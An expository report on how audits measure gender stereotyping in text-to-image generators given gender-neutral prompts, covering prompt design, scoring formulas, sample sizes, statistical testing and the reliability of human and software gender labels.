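# Measuring gender stereotyping in image generators when the prompt does not mention gender

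## What happens when a prompt for a picture leaves gender out?

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is a program that produces pictures from a written description, called the prompt. Many prompts, such as "a photo of an engineer", ask for a person without giving a gender. The picture will nearly always show someone whom viewers take for a man or a woman, so it contains a detail that the prompt did not. Since 2022, researchers have generated large numbers of these pictures, counted the men and women in them, and asked whether the counts follow stereotypes about who does what work.

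Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, prompted four successive versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator that anyone can download, for pictures of an engineer. They used five wordings, including "a photo of", "a headshot of" and "a person working as", none of which specified a gender. They made 20 pictures per wording from each version, or 100 per version. In every version, 96 or 97 per cent of the pictures showed a man.

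### Where the missing details come from

A generator learns from a very large collection of pictures with accompanying text, much of it from the web. Most of the generators that researchers have studied are diffusion models. *DALL-Eval* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022) describes how these models start from an image of pure noise and remove the noise step by step, using the text to guide each step, until a clear picture remains. The same prompt gives a different picture when the starting noise is different.

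It is therefore more useful to think of a generator as a probability distribution over pictures, from which each picture is one random draw. For gender the quantity of interest is

P(gender | prompt),

the probability that the picture shows a given gender, given the prompt. If P(man | "a photo of an engineer") is 0.96, then in the long run 96 pictures in every 100 will show a man. Nobody typed that number into the program. It results from the training pictures, their captions and whatever the developer did afterwards, and an outsider can only estimate it by drawing many pictures and counting.

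Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, looked for where in the network an image generator settles details that the prompt leaves out. They give the example of "a photo of flowers", where the colour, shape and background have to come from the noise and from patterns in the training data. For gender, they generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled each picture with a separate classifier, and trained simple statistical models to predict that label from the network's internal activity. The predictions worked best on the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another, and less well on the cross-attention layers, through which the text enters. When the team adjusted the activity of a few self-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 during generation, the distance between the gender split and its target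 fell from 0.564 to 0.087. So the gender that a prompt omits seems to take shape along with the rest of the picture, at least in this model.

A prompt for a picture of a person is underspecified if it leaves out an attribute the picture will have to show. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) points out that every description of reasonable length is underspecified in some way. It will not give the light source or the texture of the carpet. "A monkey cutting a cake" implies a knife without mentioning one, and people in pictures normally wear clothes even if the text doesn't mention them.

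English grammar lets a writer describe a person at length without giving their gender. Hutchinson and colleagues offer the prompt "a boss addressing workers" and suggest that the picture may well show the boss as a man. They reason that a model will probably fill in unspecified details using correlations in its training data, so underspecified prompts carry a higher risk of stereotyping. They made this prediction in a position paper, so testing it was left to audits, which generate many pictures from fixed prompts, label them and summarise the results.

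The same paper sketches two remedies. A generator could keep the picture as vague as the text, for example by drawing a stick figure or a person facing away from the viewer. Or it could return a set of pictures diverse enough to cover the ways of reading the prompt, such as many different people for "a boss". With the second remedy, no single picture is right or wrong about the boss's gender, and only the set as a whole can be criticized.

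### One picture and a hundred

One picture of a male engineer is almost no evidence that an image generator stereotypes. A generator that drew men and women equally often would produce such a picture half the time, and one that matched the American workforce, where women are 16 per cent of engineers by Gupta and Brown's figures, would do so 84 per cent of the time. One such picture is therefore not enough to distinguish either generator from one that never draws women.

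If the 100 pictures of engineers were independent draws from an equal split of men and women, the chance of getting 96 or more men would be about 3 in 10²⁴. Under the workforce split, it would be roughly 1 in 6,000. The surplus of men is therefore very hard to attribute to chance under either comparison.

Results nearer one half need more care. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for a share p estimated from n pictures is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a share near one half, that is about 10 percentage points with 100 pictures and just over 20 points with 20 pictures. Cho and colleagues generated nine pictures per prompt, which gives a margin of about 33 points, so their results are much more informative about professions in general than about any one profession. The formula also assumes that the pictures are independent. Gupta and Brown used the same 20 random starting points for all five wordings,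 so their 100 pictures may hold somewhat less information than 100 independent ones. Their figure for engineers is an average over the five wordings.

All these studies count perceived gender, which is the gender that a viewer or a classifier would assign to the person in the picture. The person in a generated picture does not exist and has no gender identity to consult. Cho and colleagues used only two categories, male and female, on the ground that even people cannot reliably place strangers in a wider range of genders by appearance alone. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) object to two-way classifiers in general. They argue that using one assumes that gender is visible and that there are only two genders, and both assumptions are contested. They were writing about software that tags photographs of real people, who can be harmed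 by a wrong label. An invented person cannot be harmed in that way, but a count of men and women in generated pictures still relies on the same two assumptions.

### A tilt towards men is different from a stereotype

A generator's default is what it tends to show for an attribute that the prompt leaves open. Defaults are easiest to see when the prompt names no occupation. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked two commercial generators for "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", 400 times each. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image showed women more often than men, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 showed men more often. A default may be unintended, and Balestri makes no claim about what the developers wanted.

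When a prompt names an occupation, a generator can favour one gender overall and can also stereotype particular occupations, and an overall count of men and women does not separate the two. Suppose two generators are each asked for pictures of the same ten jobs. The first shows men in 75 per cent of its pictures for every job, so it has a general tilt towards men but does not stereotype the jobs. The second shows only men for five of the jobs and only women for the other five, so its overall count is even although the job completely determines the gender. In the notation above, tilt depends on the average of P(man | prompt) over many prompts, while stereotyping depends on how P(man | prompt) changes from one occupation to another in line with common beliefs about who does the job.

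Real generators both follow occupational stereotypes and tilt towards men overall. In Gupta and Brown's study, men were 97 to 100 per cent of the programmers pictured and 35 to 42 per cent of the nurses, so the occupation matters. But women are 87 per cent of registered nurses in the United States, so the share of men was far higher among the pictured nurses than among real ones. The tilt was strong enough to override the stereotype across the study's ten historically female occupations, where 57.6 per cent of the pictures showed men.

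Midjourney, a commercial generator, gave a similar mixture in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026). Across 67 occupations, each prompted once by name and once by a description of the role, 73.9 per cent of the pictures showed a man. When the prompt named the job, Midjourney produced a picture of a woman for eleven occupations. Official American figures are available for eight of these, and most workers are women in seven. One picture per prompt is too few to draw conclusions about a particular job, but the pattern across all 67 is informative.

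Definitions in the literature do not always separate the two. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) does, with separate headings for bias in default generation and bias in occupational association. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) uses a single term, "context-to-gender bias", for any case in which a gender-neutral prompt does not give women and men equal probabilities. Under that definition, both of the imaginary generators are biased, and so is one that exactly matches the gender proportions of the workforce. The equal split is built into the definition, though one might expect an argument for it.

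The distinction is older than image generators. For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson collected the top 100 Google image results for a range of occupations in July 2013 and paid people to label them. They then compared the 45 occupations that passed their checks with American labour statistics. They found a slight general shortage of women, with about 45 per cent women expected in the results for a job that was half female. They also found some evidence, though statistically weaker, that the results exaggerated each job's existing imbalance. The two effects added up in male-dominated jobs but roughly cancelled out in female-dominated ones, where the share of women looked about right even though both distortions were present.

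Audits of image generators adopted much of this design. Cho and colleagues, who believed their audit was the first of its kind, prompted for "a person who works as" each of 83 professions and measured how far the results were from an even distribution. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), Naik and Nushi compared pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E 2 with labour statistics and image-search results. In 2024, Wu and colleagues tabulated 20 evaluation studies, most of which used occupations. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) extended the prompts to everyday activities, objects and settings. It used 3,217 gender-neutral prompts, with 200 pictures per prompt from five models. Women appeared mostly in scenes of care and contact with people, while men appeared mostly in technical work and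 physical labour.

### From a count of pictures to a claim of harm

In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished two kinds of harm, and most of this literature still uses their distinction. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) defines both. Allocative harm, which the paper calls "allocational", arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. Representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. A hiring program that rejects qualified women engineers does allocative harm. A generator that hardly ever draws a woman engineer doesn't deny anyone a job, so any harm it does is representational.

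Representational harm has no obvious victim because, according to Katzman and colleagues, it affects the standing of a whole group in society, and so all its members, rather than injuring particular individuals. Blodgett and colleagues advise treating it as bad in its own right and saying explicitly what is harmful, to whom and why. Studies can instead appeal to later allocative harm, arguing for example that the pictures will spread a stereotype that will deprive someone of a job. Blodgett and colleagues found this kind of argument in much of the work on language software. Of the 146 papers they reviewed, 21 per cent gave allocative harm as a motivation, but only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

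The word "stereotype" is also defined in different ways. Kay and colleagues define it as a belief that members of a group generally share some trait or behaviour, which may be accurate. Katzman and colleagues define it as an over-generalised belief that helps to keep a harmful social hierarchy in place. Harm is part of the second definition but has to be shown separately under the first. An audit measures an association between occupations and perceived gender in a set of pictures, not beliefs or hierarchies. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) describes harms of this type as theoretical constructs, which researchers have to infer from what they can observe.

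It helps to write the inference out, with the engineers as the example:

1. Asked for an engineer of no stated gender, the generator produced these 100 pictures.
2. Viewers would take the people in 96 of them for men.
3. The share of men is therefore 96 per cent, which is 46 points from an equal split.
4. An unbiased generator would have shown fewer men.
5. The surplus of men does representational harm to women.

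The pictures may depend on the wording of the prompt and the version of the software. The labels came from DeepFace, a face-analysis program trained mainly on real photographs. One of the two authors checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with DeepFace on 48. The score is simple to calculate, but pooling it over many jobs would have hidden the stereotyping in the generator that drew five jobs as all men and five as all women. The surplus also depends on the baseline, which is the distribution the output is compared with. It is 46 points against an equal split, but only 12 against an American engineering workforce that is 84 per cent male.

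Someone could accept the pictures, the labels, the score and the baseline and still consistently deny that the pictures are harmful. The claim of harm needs a further premise, either that such a portrayal wrongs women whatever its effects, or that it changes what people who see the pictures believe and do. The first premise needs a moral argument. The second is empirical, but counting more engineers in generated pictures will not test it.

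## How does an audit turn pictures into a stereotyping score?

In a counting audit, researchers usually choose occupations, write prompts that leave out gender and generate a chosen number of pictures. They then discard the unusable pictures, label the people in the rest as men or women, combine the labels into a score and test the score against chance. The details vary widely. Wu and colleagues found that some audits took their prompts from templates, others from existing captions or language models. Some used human labellers, others used various kinds of software, and there was no standard approach to evaluation. Two audits can therefore give the same generator different scores even if neither is wrong.

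### Occupations and wordings

An average over occupations depends on which occupations are included. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, gave 13 commercial generators the same 75 prompts: 25 for stereotypically male jobs, 25 for stereotypically female jobs and 25 for jobs without a strong stereotype. Men appeared in 61 per cent of the pictures. At the rates Contreras measured, replacing the 25 unstereotyped jobs with stereotypically male ones would have raised the figure to about 70 per cent, with no change in the generators. Girrbach and colleagues avoided hand-picking by using all 575 occupations on a US Bureau of Labor Statistics list. But a simple average over such a list gives an occupation with a few thousand workers the same weight as one with millions.

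Choosing prompts by their results is riskier. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from 4,705 recorded stereotypes about gender, race, professions and other attributes, and kept the 1,831 for which the generator Qwen-Image, given a neutral prompt, produced pictures that leaned towards the stereotype. This suited its purpose of testing what happens when a user asks for the opposite of a default. But prompts chosen this way cannot show how common stereotyping is, and some will have passed by luck. When the team ran 300 of the kept prompts again with new random seeds, the average lean fell from 1.73 to 1.20, on a measure built from ratings between 0 and 5. *Strike a POSE* (2026), a study of how generators depict men and women at work, guards against such luck by using four separate sets of seeds. It reports how well its correction worked only on pictures from a set that was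 not used in the earlier choices.

Most audits put each occupation into a template such as "a photo of a ___". The rest of the template must not hint at gender, which is hard to ensure. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) used a language model to write ten paraphrases for each of 12 occupations, all meant to be neutral. Those for "model" included a close-up with "minimalist makeup" and a photo of a model "showcasing jewelry". A surplus of women in those pictures could come from the makeup and jewelry as much as from the occupation.

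Bare templates largely avoid this problem. Dai and colleagues had a language model look for cues to either side in a sample of 300 stereotypes. It found none in 98 per cent of the "a photo of" templates, but none in only 37 per cent of the fuller scenes. However, a subject's lean in a template poorly predicted its lean in a scene, even when the scene had no cues. An audit that uses only bare templates may therefore be a poor guide to results from the longer prompts that people also write.

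Even two neutral wordings can give different results. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, Midjourney drew men in 82.1 per cent of pictures when the prompt named the occupation and in 65.7 per cent when it described the role. Averaging over several wordings makes the result depend less on any one of them. Girrbach and colleagues opened their prompts in five ways: "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague".

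### Seeds, refusals and discarded pictures

A random seed is a number that fixes the starting noise, so anyone with the same software can make the same picture again. Gupta and Brown reused their 20 seeds across occupations, versions and wordings. This makes comparisons between occupations cleaner because the starting noise is the same, but any peculiarity of those 20 seeds affects every result.

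Some seeds affect pictures in consistent ways. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports a classifier that could identify the seed behind a picture with over 99.9 per cent accuracy. Certain seeds consistently gave greyscale pictures or pictures with borders. In *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024), researchers asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects of various kinds. For kinds of object they had not used before, the best seed gave the right number 38.3 per cent of the time and the worst 17.5 per cent. Neither study looked at gender, but seeds probably affect it too, at least to some extent. Dai and colleagues found that a prompt's gender lean under one seed correlated at only 0.62 with its lean under another. They put the reliability of a three-seed average at 0.83.

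Commercial generators also refuse some prompts. In Contreras's audit, Amazon's Titan Image Generator refused nine of the 25 prompts for stereotypically male jobs, most of them for figures of authority. Twelve of the 16 pictures it produced, or 75 per cent, showed men. The share across all 25 prompts could have been anywhere from 48 per cent, if the nine missing pictures had all shown women, to 84 per cent, if they had all shown men. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2 per cent of the neutral requests from Dai and colleagues.

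Some of the generated pictures are unusable. Girrbach and colleagues used software to find each person in a picture and crop the picture to that person, then asked a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, for the person's gender. They discarded pictures that contained nobody, nobody whose gender was clear, or both a man and a woman. They also dropped any prompt for which a generator gave fewer than 100 usable pictures out of 200. These rules left 94 per cent of the pictures for occupation prompts, but only 64 per cent of those for prompts that paired a person with an object.

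Other audits use different rules for discarding pictures. *The Bias Amplification Paradox*, a study of Stable Diffusion and its training data, kept only pictures with a single face and a predicted gender probability of at least 0.9. In *BiasIG* (2026), the software reruns its labelling model if it returns "unknown" and discards the picture if the failure persists.

Discarding pictures distorts the share of men if the discarded pictures differ from the kept ones. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) found that the generator Stable Cascade always drew buildings for "an architect". For "an astronaut", most pictures from the four generators showed a faceless figure in a helmet. Only 93 of 200 pictures were usable, so the published gender split for astronauts describes fewer than half of the pictures. The helmeted figures were still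 valid responses to the prompt. Hutchinson and colleagues had suggested that a generator could keep a picture as vague as its text, and these pictures do so by leaving gender unclear, but an audit that counts men and women discards them.

### The formulas

Suppose that the labels are correct, which they are not always, and that M usable pictures for a prompt show a man and F show a woman. The share of men is

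p = M / (M + F).

Skew is the distance from an equal split:

skew = |p − 0.5|.

Skew runs from 0 to 0.5. Gupta and Brown multiply it by 100 and call the result a "stereotype score". The name is slightly misleading, because skew is an absolute value and doesn't show which gender is overrepresented. A generator that drew every nurse as a man would get the same maximum score as one that drew every nurse as a woman, though only the second would be following the stereotype. Some other measures are versions of skew under different names. Mean absolute deviation, which appears several times in the table by Wu and colleagues, equals skew when there are two genders. Contreras's "fairness score" is 1 minus twice the average skew of the three groups of jobs.

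To compare p with a baseline b, such as the share of men in the workforce, one can subtract:

gap = p − b.

A positive gap means more men than in the baseline. (Gupta and Brown subtract shares of women, so their signs are the other way round.) Amplification asks instead whether the generated pictures are more lopsided than the baseline:

amplification = |p − 0.5| − |b − 0.5|.

*The Bias Amplification Paradox* uses this formula, takes b from training pictures, and leaves out occupations where p and b lie on opposite sides of one half. Otherwise, a job with 30 per cent men in the baseline and 70 per cent in the generated pictures would have an amplification of zero despite a gap of 40 points. Contreras divides the two distances from one half instead of subtracting them, which gives a percentage increase. This percentage is unstable when the baseline is nearly even. A move from 52 to 58 per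 cent men, for example, would count as an amplification of 300 per cent. Contreras applies it only to averages over groups of strongly gender-typed jobs, which avoids this problem. Gap and amplification both depend on b, so readers can interpret them only if the audit names its baseline.

Entropy measures how evenly the pictures are spread over the two genders:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

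Entropy is 1 at an equal split and 0 if everyone has the same gender. It changes slowly near an equal split and quickly near 0 or 100 per cent men, falling to 0.97 at 60 per cent men, 0.47 at 90 per cent and 0.08 at 99 per cent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports entropy under the name "skew", so a higher "skew" there means more balanced pictures, the reverse of how this report uses the word.

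The same document defines heterogeneous output frequency, the share of prompts that give more than one gender in 20 generations. For a single prompt and n independent pictures, the probability of getting both genders is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Prompt sensitivity is the standard deviation of p across the templates for one occupation. With k templates, shares p₁ to pₖ and their average p̄, it is

sensitivity = √( Σ(pⱼ − p̄)² / (k − 1) ).

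If five wordings gave 90, 90, 80, 80 and 60 per cent men, the average would be 80 per cent and the sensitivity about 12 points.

### Three invented generators

Suppose an audit covers only doctors and nurses, with equal numbers of pictures of each. Generator A draws every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman. Generator B draws men and women equally often in both jobs. Generator C draws men 90 per cent of the time in both. An audit that measured these shares exactly would get the following scores.

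| | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men among doctors | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Men among nurses | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Pooled share of men | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Average skew | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average entropy | 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Expected heterogeneous output frequency, 20 draws | 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Doctors' share of men minus nurses' | 100 points | 0 | 0 |

As with the ten jobs earlier, the pooled share is the same for A and B, so it hides the stereotyping. Skew and entropy distinguish them, but only if the audit computes each measure for every occupation and then averages the results. A's entropy would be a perfect 1 if it were computed on the pooled pictures.

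Skew and entropy do not separate stereotyping from a general tilt toward one gender, however. C is nearly as skewed as A, but its images of doctors and nurses have similar shares of men. Only the last row of the table, the difference between the occupations, distinguishes A from the rest. To measure stereotyping, an audit needs a difference like this, such as the share of men in male-typed jobs minus the share in female-typed jobs.

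Two real generators in Contreras's results are much like A and B. Both look balanced overall, with men in 46.7 per cent of the pictures from Runway's Gen-4 and 48.6 per cent of those from Amazon's Nova Canvas. But Gen-4 drew men in 96 per cent of its pictures for stereotypically male jobs and 4 per cent for stereotypically female ones, while the figures for Nova Canvas were 64 and 37.5 per cent. Pooling results across generators can hide just as much. The two generators that Balestri tested have opposite defaults, but their pooled figure is 61.5 per cent women.

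Generator C also shows that heterogeneous output frequency can be high even when few pictures show women. With 20 draws, the chance that a prompt gives both genders is 1 − 0.9²⁰ − 0.1²⁰, or about 0.88, although the entropy is only 0.47 and on average two of the 20 pictures show a woman. The chance also depends on the number of draws. For the same generator, it would be 0.41 with five draws, 0.65 with ten and 0.99 with fifty. OpenAI acknowledges that more resampling gives better results on this measure. Two such frequencies are comparable only if both come from the same number of draws.

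### How many pictures are enough?

Real audits estimate p from a limited number of pictures, and that number varies greatly. The last column of the table gives the usual 95 per cent margin of error, which would be about 22 points for 20 pictures. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) is at the low end, with ten pictures for each combination of occupation, generator and type of prompt.

| Audit | Occupations | Neutral wordings per occupation | Pictures per occupation and generator | Margin at an even split |
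|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | 75 | 1 | 1 | not meaningful |
| *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* | 5 | 1 | 10 | ±31 points |
| Hammad and Sowah | 30 | 1 | 50 | ±14 points |
| Gupta and Brown | 20 | 5 | 100 | ±10 points |
| Girrbach and colleagues | 575 | 5 | 200 | ±7 points |
| *The Bias Amplification Paradox* | 62 | 4 | 2,000 | ±2 points |

These margins assume that no pictures are discarded. For a difference between two generators, the margin is about 1.4 times as wide, or 14 points with 100 pictures from each. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, can also calculate the sample needed to detect a given difference. By the usual formula, an audit needs about 385 pictures from each generator to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between one that shows 50 per cent men and one that shows 60 per cent.

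The usual margin also fails when the pictures are nearly all alike. If 20 pictures out of 20 show men, the formula gives a margin of zero, which implies that the generator never draws women. Yet generator C would produce 20 men out of 20 in 12 per cent of samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using such formulas, which rely on the central limit theorem, on samples smaller than a few hundred. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, would put the true share of men between 84 and 100 per cent.

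Small samples also push some scores in a fixed direction. Skew can't be negative, so chance departures from one half raise the average instead of cancelling out. Generator B has no real skew, but its measured skew would average about 12 points with ten pictures per occupation, 9 with 20 and 4 with 100. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultShift*, met the same problem when they measured how the default colours of objects change if a faster generator replaces a slower one. They estimated how far apart two samples from the same generator would be by chance and subtracted that noise floor from the measured distance, a correction that would also work for gender.

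Prompt sensitivity also has a noise floor, and it is high. Gupta and Brown calculated sensitivity from five wordings with 20 pictures each. Even if the wording made no difference, independent samples of that size would give a sensitivity of roughly 10 points for a job split evenly between men and women, and under 4 points for a job with 97 per cent men. Their averages for the four versions of Stable Diffusion ran from 9.6 to 13.3 points. Some of that is probably noise, though their reuse of seeds may have reduced it. They also found higher sensitivity for historically female occupations than for historically male ones. Chance alone would produce some difference in that direction, because the pictures of female occupations were closer to an even split.

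### Why 2,000 pictures may be worth only 59

The margins above apply to one generator's pictures of one occupation. Audits often make a wider claim about occupations in general, and pictures of the same occupation are not independent evidence for that claim. Generator A is the extreme case. After one picture of a doctor, another 99 add nothing to what we know about how A draws plumbers, so 100 pictures of doctors and 100 of nurses provide only as much evidence about occupations in general as one picture of each.

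Survey statisticians express this as a design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an average. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of pictures per occupation and ρ is the correlation between pictures of the same occupation. For generator A, ρ is 1. For B and C it is 0, because knowing the occupation does not help to predict the gender.

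Most generators lie in between. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a simple case for language models, in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. If the share of men were spread the same way across occupations, ρ would be one third. For 20 occupations with 100 pictures each, the design effect would be 34, so the 2,000 pictures would be as informative as about 59 independent ones. The margin of error for the average over occupations would be 13 percentage points instead of 2.

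Adding occupations would narrow the margin, while adding pictures of the same 20 occupations would hardly change it. In the same case, 200 occupations with ten pictures each would bring the margin down to about 4 points, and 2,000 occupations with one picture each to about 2. Contreras's design, with one picture per job from each generator, has this advantage, but such an audit cannot measure how any one generator draws any one job.

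Some published tests ignore the grouping of pictures by occupation or prompt. Gupta and Brown tested whether men were a majority in their 4,000 pictures of ten historically female occupations, and got a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻²². (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from an even split if the true split were even.) Men were a minority of the nurses but 80 to 92 per cent of the cleaners, depending on the version. The test makes it practically certain that these versions favour men across these ten occupations with these prompts. But it treats the 4,000 pictures as independent, and ten occupations that differ this much are weak evidence about other occupations. Contreras's test of the overall 61 per cent has a similar flaw, since the 965 pictures came from only 75 prompts.

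One better method, recommended by Miller, is to use clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups. On one reading test with several questions per passage, they were three times as large as the ordinary ones. Another is to resample whole groups instead of single items, as *evalci* does. Yin and colleagues resampled their 48 objects this way and found that the results clustered much more by object than by wording. Both methods need a fair number of groups, but many audits have no more than 30 occupations. According to *GYROval*, the usual minimum is about 50, and with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent actually have one of 8 to 12 per cent.

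### Testing many jobs at once

An audit of many occupations and several generators may test each combination separately. Hammad and Sowah compared 30 occupations in four generators, 120 combinations in all, with an even split and counted a p-value below 0.05 as a sign of bias. If all four generators had been balanced, about six combinations would still have fallen below 0.05 by chance. Hammad and Sowah report more than 110, far too many for chance to explain, but individual results may still be unsound. For example, they give a p-value of 0.004 for DALL-E 3's pictures of AI researchers, 65 per cent of which show women. That value is correct for 100 pictures, but the study describes using 50 per occupation, which would give a p-value between 0.03 and 0.07, borderline even for a single test.

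Two corrections are common. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. With 120 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/120, the next below 0.05/119, and so on until one fails. A set of 50 pictures would need at least 38 of one gender to pass the first threshold, compared with 33 for an uncorrected test. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Gupta and Brown applied to their ten tests, is less strict and limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the results declared significant. The correction has to cover every comparison the researchers made, so *evalci* runs all the pairwise comparisons between models and adjusts them together, instead of letting users correct only the ones they report.

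Correction makes real differences harder to detect, so a non-significant result after correction is weak evidence of balance. Contreras found no significant difference between Nova Canvas's pictures for male-typed and female-typed jobs (corrected p = 0.89) and took this as a sign that the generator was close to parity. An uncorrected test on the same 49 pictures gives a p-value of about 0.06. The measured difference was 26.5 points, with a margin of about 27 points either way, so the true difference could be close to zero or more than 50 points.

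## How reliably can gender be read from a generated picture?

Generating more pictures reduces the error due to chance, but not the error due to wrong labels. If a labeller mistakes one woman in ten for a man, the measured share of men will be too high whether there are 20 pictures per occupation or 2,000.

A label records perceived gender, so it is correct if viewers would agree with it. Some researchers therefore compare labels with people's judgements of the same pictures. Others ask the generator for a man or a woman and check whether the label matches the request.

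### Labels from people

The most direct method is to have several people label each picture and keep the majority label. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) labelled 15,000 pictures of hospital staff by hand and used votes for the few in which surgical masks or head coverings hid the usual cues. Every vote was unanimous. Gender was clear in most of the other pictures because the six generators drew people with strongly marked sex characteristics. The study replaced 68 pictures that showed both a man and a woman, or nobody.

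Independent labellers usually agree as well, but the percentage of agreement can be flattering. Suppose two people each call nine pictures in ten a man, choosing at random. They will agree on 82 per cent of the pictures without having looked at any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), a study of safety problems in image generators, two people agreed on gender for 95.6 per cent of the pictures, but kappa was only 0.776. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 80 per cent agreement. Contreras found nearly the same percentage, 96.4, when one person checked the audit's scoring software on 140 pictures. Kappa was 0.92, because chance agreement was only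 about 55 per cent.

*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* had four people label gender, with "ambiguous" as an option, and their agreement was 0.82 on a version of kappa for more than two people. In *ContextBias* (2026), three people agreed more with one another (0.89) than their consensus agreed with the study's software (0.82). That comparison pools 23 questions about the pictures, so it doesn't give an error rate for gender.

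A majority vote removes the errors of individual labellers but keeps any assumption that most of them share. If all three labellers assume that a masked surgeon is a man, the vote is unanimous and the label comes from the stereotype. That is acceptable if the aim is to record what viewers perceive, but not if the aim is to record what the generator drew, because the labellers have then added some of the stereotyping themselves.

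In Contreras's check, the person and the software typically disagreed when cues were unclear, such as when a face was obscured, and the person inferred a gender more readily. The software classified each picture only as showing a man or not, so unclear figures that it could not identify as men were counted with the women. An audit that excluded these unclear figures would report a higher share of men from the same pictures.

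### Labels from software

DeepFace and FairFace, two widely used face classifiers, first find the face and crop the picture to it. A neural network trained on photographs of real people then scores the face for each gender, and the label is the gender with the higher score.

The first stage fails if the face is hidden or drawn in an unusual style. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used eight generators to make portraits of people with various emotions. When the prompt named no emotion, the detector rejected at most 1.8 per cent of any generator's pictures. For fearful people, it rejected 29.1 per cent of Wan2.1's pictures and 20.7 per cent of Stable Diffusion 3.5's, mostly because hands covered the faces. It also rejected cartoon-style pictures. The team replaced each rejected picture, so its results describe only people with visible, fairly realistic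 faces.

Gupta and Brown, by contrast, ran DeepFace without enforcing face detection. With this setting, DeepFace analyses the whole picture if it finds no face, so every picture gets a label. Their statement that all 8,100 pictures had detected faces is therefore hard to interpret.

CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, can be used to label gender even when no face is visible. A researcher supplies two captions, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman". CLIP turns the picture and both captions into lists of numbers, and the caption whose numbers are closer to the picture's becomes the label. This works for a masked or cartoon figure, but it always assigns one of the two captions, even if the picture fits neither. Unless the researcher crops the picture first, the clothes, tools and room also affect the result.

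The setting of a picture can contain a lot of information about a person's gender. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which Nicole Meister and colleagues examined collections of photographs. Features such as particular background colours predicted a person's gender even after the researchers had removed the person from the picture.

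Researchers can ask a vision-language model directly about a person's gender and let it express doubt. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used three such models to label people in pictures from the web. The models were told to answer only if they were sure and were given an "unclear" option. The order of the options was shuffled because models can favour a particular letter. Agreement between the three models reached a kappa of 0.735, and they sometimes disagreed even about "male" and "female". Generated portraits are probably easier to label than assorted web pictures, but the result shows that the choice of model can change the labels.

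In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.2 as their main judge and checked it and a second model, InternVL3, against OpenAI's GPT-4o. Agreement with GPT-4o was 82 per cent for Llama 3.2 and 91 per cent for InternVL3. These rates cover gender, ethnicity, age and appearance together. They also measure agreement between models rather than with people, and two models can agree because they make the same mistake. Dai and colleagues compared people's and models' ratings of how stereotyped a picture was, and found that agreement can be high on average but poor in single cases.

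### Tests in which the gender is known

Researchers can test gender classifiers without human labellers by stating the gender in the prompt. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) asked two generators for groups of two to four people who all had the same race and gender, such as three Black women. They kept only the pictures in which a detector found the right number of faces, which left 1,832 faces. CLIP labelled 99.9 per cent of them correctly, FairFace 99.7 per cent and DeepFace 92.7 per cent.

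Wei and colleagues ran a larger test, with 40,000 pictures from their eight generators. FairFace classified gender correctly in 99.2 per cent of them, but DeepFace in only 81.3 per cent. The requested people ranged from small children to people over 60. Children's faces offer fewer cues to gender, which may explain part of DeepFace's lower score.

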